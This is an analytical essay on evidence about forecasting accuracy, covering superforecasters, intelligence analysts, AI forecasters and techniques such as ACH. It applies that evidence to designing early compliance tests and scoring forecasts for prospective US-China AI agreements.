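The US intelligence community funded a forecasting contest from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. The organisers chose questions for which a sensible probability lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could score well by predicting near-certainties. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts.

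The team also ran experiments inside the contest, randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. After the first year, the team put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their scores did not slip in the second year, which suggests that luck did not explain their earlier success.

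The study used a scale from 0 to 2, so its scores must be halved for comparison with those above. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.23 in the first week of a question and 0.13 in the last, when the answer was nearly known. The superforecasters already averaged about 0.13 in the first week.

Canadian intelligence analysts did even better, though on different questions. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and experts from outside their division judged what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which the formula breaks down as 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about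 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's first study.

The analysts were also underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. The researchers suggest that analysts who must defend their work to sceptical managers learn to be cautious. A reader who knew about the underconfidence could correct for it by treating a 75% forecast from this division as 90%, but the researchers warn against applying the same correction to another agency without first studying its record.

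The analysts chose what to predict, and some of it was easy, but this doesn't fully explain their accuracy. One easy forecast, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. On the forecasts that experts rated as harder, an event that happened had still received a higher probability than one that didn't about 91% of the time. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely", and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

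For AI agreements, the forecasts that the Canadian study left out matter more than those it included. It excluded conditional forecasts, such as whether an agreement would be approved if it were signed. Its main results also omitted about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event sharply enough. The study shows that analysts can be very good at predicting events in countries they know, up to about a year ahead. It is weaker evidence that they could predict whether a ministry would still be enforcing a rule two years after a deal that has yet to be signed.

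American intelligence agencies have also let analysts bet on events in an internal prediction market. Researchers disagree about whether the market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports, because they had to ask readers what probability each report implied. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that the readers' answers closely followed their own opinions, which were about as accurate as the market. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the reports had included numerical probabilities.

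### AI forecasters

Evidence since the summer of 2026 suggests that AI systems can match the best human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Human professionals were still ahead about a year earlier, finishing above the bots in four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025 (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

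The institute acknowledges a weakness in the claim of parity, which is that it compares new AI systems with an old human score, since superforecasters' predictions were last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its own project's experiments showed that teams forecast better than individuals.

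Its other criticism, that the machines may be copying market prices, has independent support. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on the test had reliably beaten the market price it was shown. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this does not prove that people are better. But betting markets rarely cover questions like whether China's State Council will submit an agreement for ratification, so a system that depends on prices would have little to copy.

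AI systems may have particular trouble with conditional questions. In a test in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts told the blog that the systems had probably improved since but were still worse than top superforecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that the best human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. If capabilities jump between signature and approval, that alone could make a forecast about approval wrong.

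A fair test of an AI forecaster has to use events that have not happened yet. If a model is asked about an old treaty, for example whether Russia would ratify START II, and told to answer as a 1996 analyst, its training data probably includes the outcome. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts claims of parity that rest on questions with known answers.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government. But no human or AI forecaster can yet have a record of predicting whether a US-China AI agreement will be approved or enforced, because none of the five commitments so far needed a legislature's approval or restricted a company.

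### Techniques that are supposed to help

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured techniques to protect them from their own biases. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. An analyst might use it to study why a counterpart has not carried out an agreement. The counterpart may be unwilling, unable to get approval or unable to control its companies, for example. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table, lists the evidence down the side and rates how well each item fits each explanation. She then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

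That last step ignores evidence in favour of an explanation. Suppose four reports strongly suggest that the government cannot control its companies, and one strongly suggests that it can. Suppose also that the only evidence that it does not want the agreement is one ambiguous speech, and one other report mildly contradicts that explanation. ACH ranks unwillingness first because the evidence against it is weaker. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also point out that the technique departs from the laws of probability when some explanations were much more likely than others to begin with. It does not prompt analysts to ask how often governments in this position turn out to be unwilling.

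*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* reports an experiment in which fifty intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to use that method (ACH) or not. They judged which of four tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts who used ACH missed them by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

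Analysis of competing hypotheses helped analysts see which facts were most useful but did not improve their estimates, whereas simple arithmetic did. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to total 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

This was a small experiment on analysts with little experience, and the puzzle contained no lies or missing files. ACH might still be useful in real work if it led an analyst to consider an explanation she had overlooked. But Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted methods like ACH because respected insiders endorsed them, without testing them properly, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse.

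Structured analogies, another technique, has done better in trials. Experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is and note how it ended. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that this raised the accuracy of predictions about decisions in eight conflicts from 32% to 46%. That is a small sample, and the predictions were still wrong more often than right. For a cap on training runs, experts might compare SALT II, the Kyoto Protocol and the Montreal Protocol, and would learn something even from disagreeing about which is closest.

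### Tests that negotiators can build in

Negotiators can include small obligations that fall due early in a large agreement. Analysts can predict whether the counterpart will meet them, then check those predictions before the agreement as a whole succeeds or fails.

A good early obligation is one that a government without the necessary powers would probably miss. For instance, each government could promise to find out from its five largest AI companies, within 90 days, how many large training runs they had done in the past six months, and to tell the other side the total. Suppose 90% of governments able to enforce a reporting rule would do this on time, but only 30% of those unable to enforce one. An analyst who started with a 50% probability that the counterpart could enforce such a rule should move to 75% if it delivers on time and to about 12% if it doesn't. The United States might struggle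 with this test as much as China, since it no longer has a rule that makes companies report such runs.

If the obligation is only to name a contact person, nearly every government will meet it and the analyst will learn almost nothing. Early obligations also test capacity better than will, because a government that plans to cheat later has reason to behave well at first. Russia admitted foreign inspectors to its non-military biological sites in 1993 and 1994, but it never admitted them to its main military institutes.

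The two governments could use drills to test the incident channel agreed in September 2026. One side would report an invented accident at an unannounced hour, and both would record how long it took to reach someone who could find out which company was involved and order it to act. If nobody could do so within a day, the governments would learn where the channel was weak before they needed it. A successful drill would not show that anyone will answer in a real crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

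Each government could also give the other a list of officials, their legal powers over companies and their deputies. A list is easy to write, so the test would be whether each official used those powers at least once within six months, perhaps by ordering a company to hand over a safety report. The list would also need updating. If a post on it stayed empty for months, as the top job at the American testing centre has, the other side would have a reason to lower its estimate of that government's ability to enforce an agreement.

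Independent measurement is the strongest test, as when air samples exposed CFC-11 emissions from China. For training runs, engineers would first have to show that their method works by hiding some runs in a cooperating data centre and asking inspectors to find them. Even with good inspectors, most alarms could be false if forbidden runs are rare. Inspectors who catch 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flag 10% of permitted ones would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones if 50 of 1,000 runs were forbidden. The agreement would therefore need a second check before either side accused the other of cheating.

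### Whether talking is itself a test

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that the United States and China each make their own AI safer for their own reasons, while exchanging testing methods and warnings. In his view, this exchange does not depend on trust, and any binding deal would be a bonus.

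Sheehan favors talks partly because they produce evidence. American officials can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, but he argues that a long technical conversation often makes it very clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. The Americans would gain confidence in what the Chinese understand rather than in what they intend. To predict what China might do, Sheehan says, they should combine what they learn with a sober analysis of its interests.

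One objection is that a well-prepared delegation can fake seriousness. A Chinese or American delegation could bring its best scientists, rehearse its answers and talk fluently about tests that no regulator in its own country uses.

The objection is weaker when assessing what a government understands than what it intends. A government can't fake a detailed discussion of how to test whether a model can design a virus without at least some people who know how to run such tests. Hosts can make rehearsal harder by asking which tests failed, or by giving both teams an unfamiliar model and a day to evaluate it. But neither method would show that the experts in the room have any influence over a company, and in both countries the people who know most about testing usually have little authority. A quiet delegation is also hard to interpret, since its members may know a great deal but have orders not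 to discuss it.

After each session, participants could write down the chance that the other country's regulator will, within a year, require companies to test for the risk discussed. If their predictions after good conversations turned out to be no more accurate than the base rate, they would know that the other side's apparent cooperation had been for show.

Sheehan also wants to keep bargaining out of the dialogue, particularly any offer of more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks reluctant concessions produce poor safety work. He may be right, and talks without commitments can still show what the other government knows. But the two sides would need at least a few small obligations, which each could keep or break, to learn whether the other can make its companies obey.

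### Why scores are hard to get

The most basic problem is that there are too few cases. Suppose an analyst gives ten agreements each a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. There is about a 17% chance that seven or more will succeed, which would make her look well calibrated or even too cautious. The United States and China may not make ten comparable AI agreements for decades.

She can build up a record faster by predicting smaller events that require the same knowledge.

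| Prediction | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The Super Intelligence Force publishes its recommendations by the end of February 2027 | Whether a new White House body can keep to a deadline |
| In June 2027, at least 80% of a sample of videos from popular Chinese AI services carry both required labels | Routine enforcement in China |
| The European Commission announces by August 2027 that it has demanded access to an AI model | Willingness to use new powers |
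| Four more parties ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention by the end of 2027 | Speed of approval after signature |

An analyst who answers these questions correctly could still be wrong about a cap on training runs, and one who misunderstands how Chinese regulators work may get several related answers wrong at once. But four results in just over a year would provide some evidence of an analyst's accuracy.

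Slow outcomes also delay feedback. In the earlier example, if the governments signed at the end of 2027 and China took a year to approve the agreement, the enforcement forecast could not come true before the end of 2030. By then the analyst would probably have another job, and a different president would be in office. Scoring each stage separately gives her some feedback sooner.

Undetected breaches can give a more accurate forecaster a worse score. Suppose governments break 30 of 100 agreements but outsiders discover only 15 of the breaches, so 85 agreements appear to have held. A forecaster who correctly gave each agreement a 70% chance of holding would have an average Brier score of 0.15, while one who said 85% would score about 0.13, and lower is better. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, anyone who had predicted that the Soviet Union would keep its promise on biological weapons would have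 seemed right. Evaluators should therefore revise enforcement scores when new breaches are discovered, and give those scores less weight where inspectors have never shown that they can find a violation.

Assessments can also change what they predict. If a government signs only when its analysts put the chance of compliance above 75%, it will never find out whether the agreements they rated at 60% would have held. Analysts who are too pessimistic would have no failures on their record, because nobody can count the opportunities the government missed. A good warning that the Senate will reject a treaty might also lead negotiators to change the terms, and the treaty might then pass because of the warning.

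A forecast of approval "given signature" is also easy to misuse because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a conditional forecast does not show what causes what. Leaders tend to sign when they already expect approval, so a 60% chance of approval after signature partly reflects their caution. If foreign pressure made a reluctant leader sign the same text, the chance could be much lower. The analyst would need to assess that case separately.

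A foreign ministry could reduce these problems by collecting its analysts' forecasts before ministers decide, and keeping the forecasts for agreements it turns down. If another country later signs a similar agreement with the same counterpart, the ministry can see whether its analysts were right to advise against the one it turned down.
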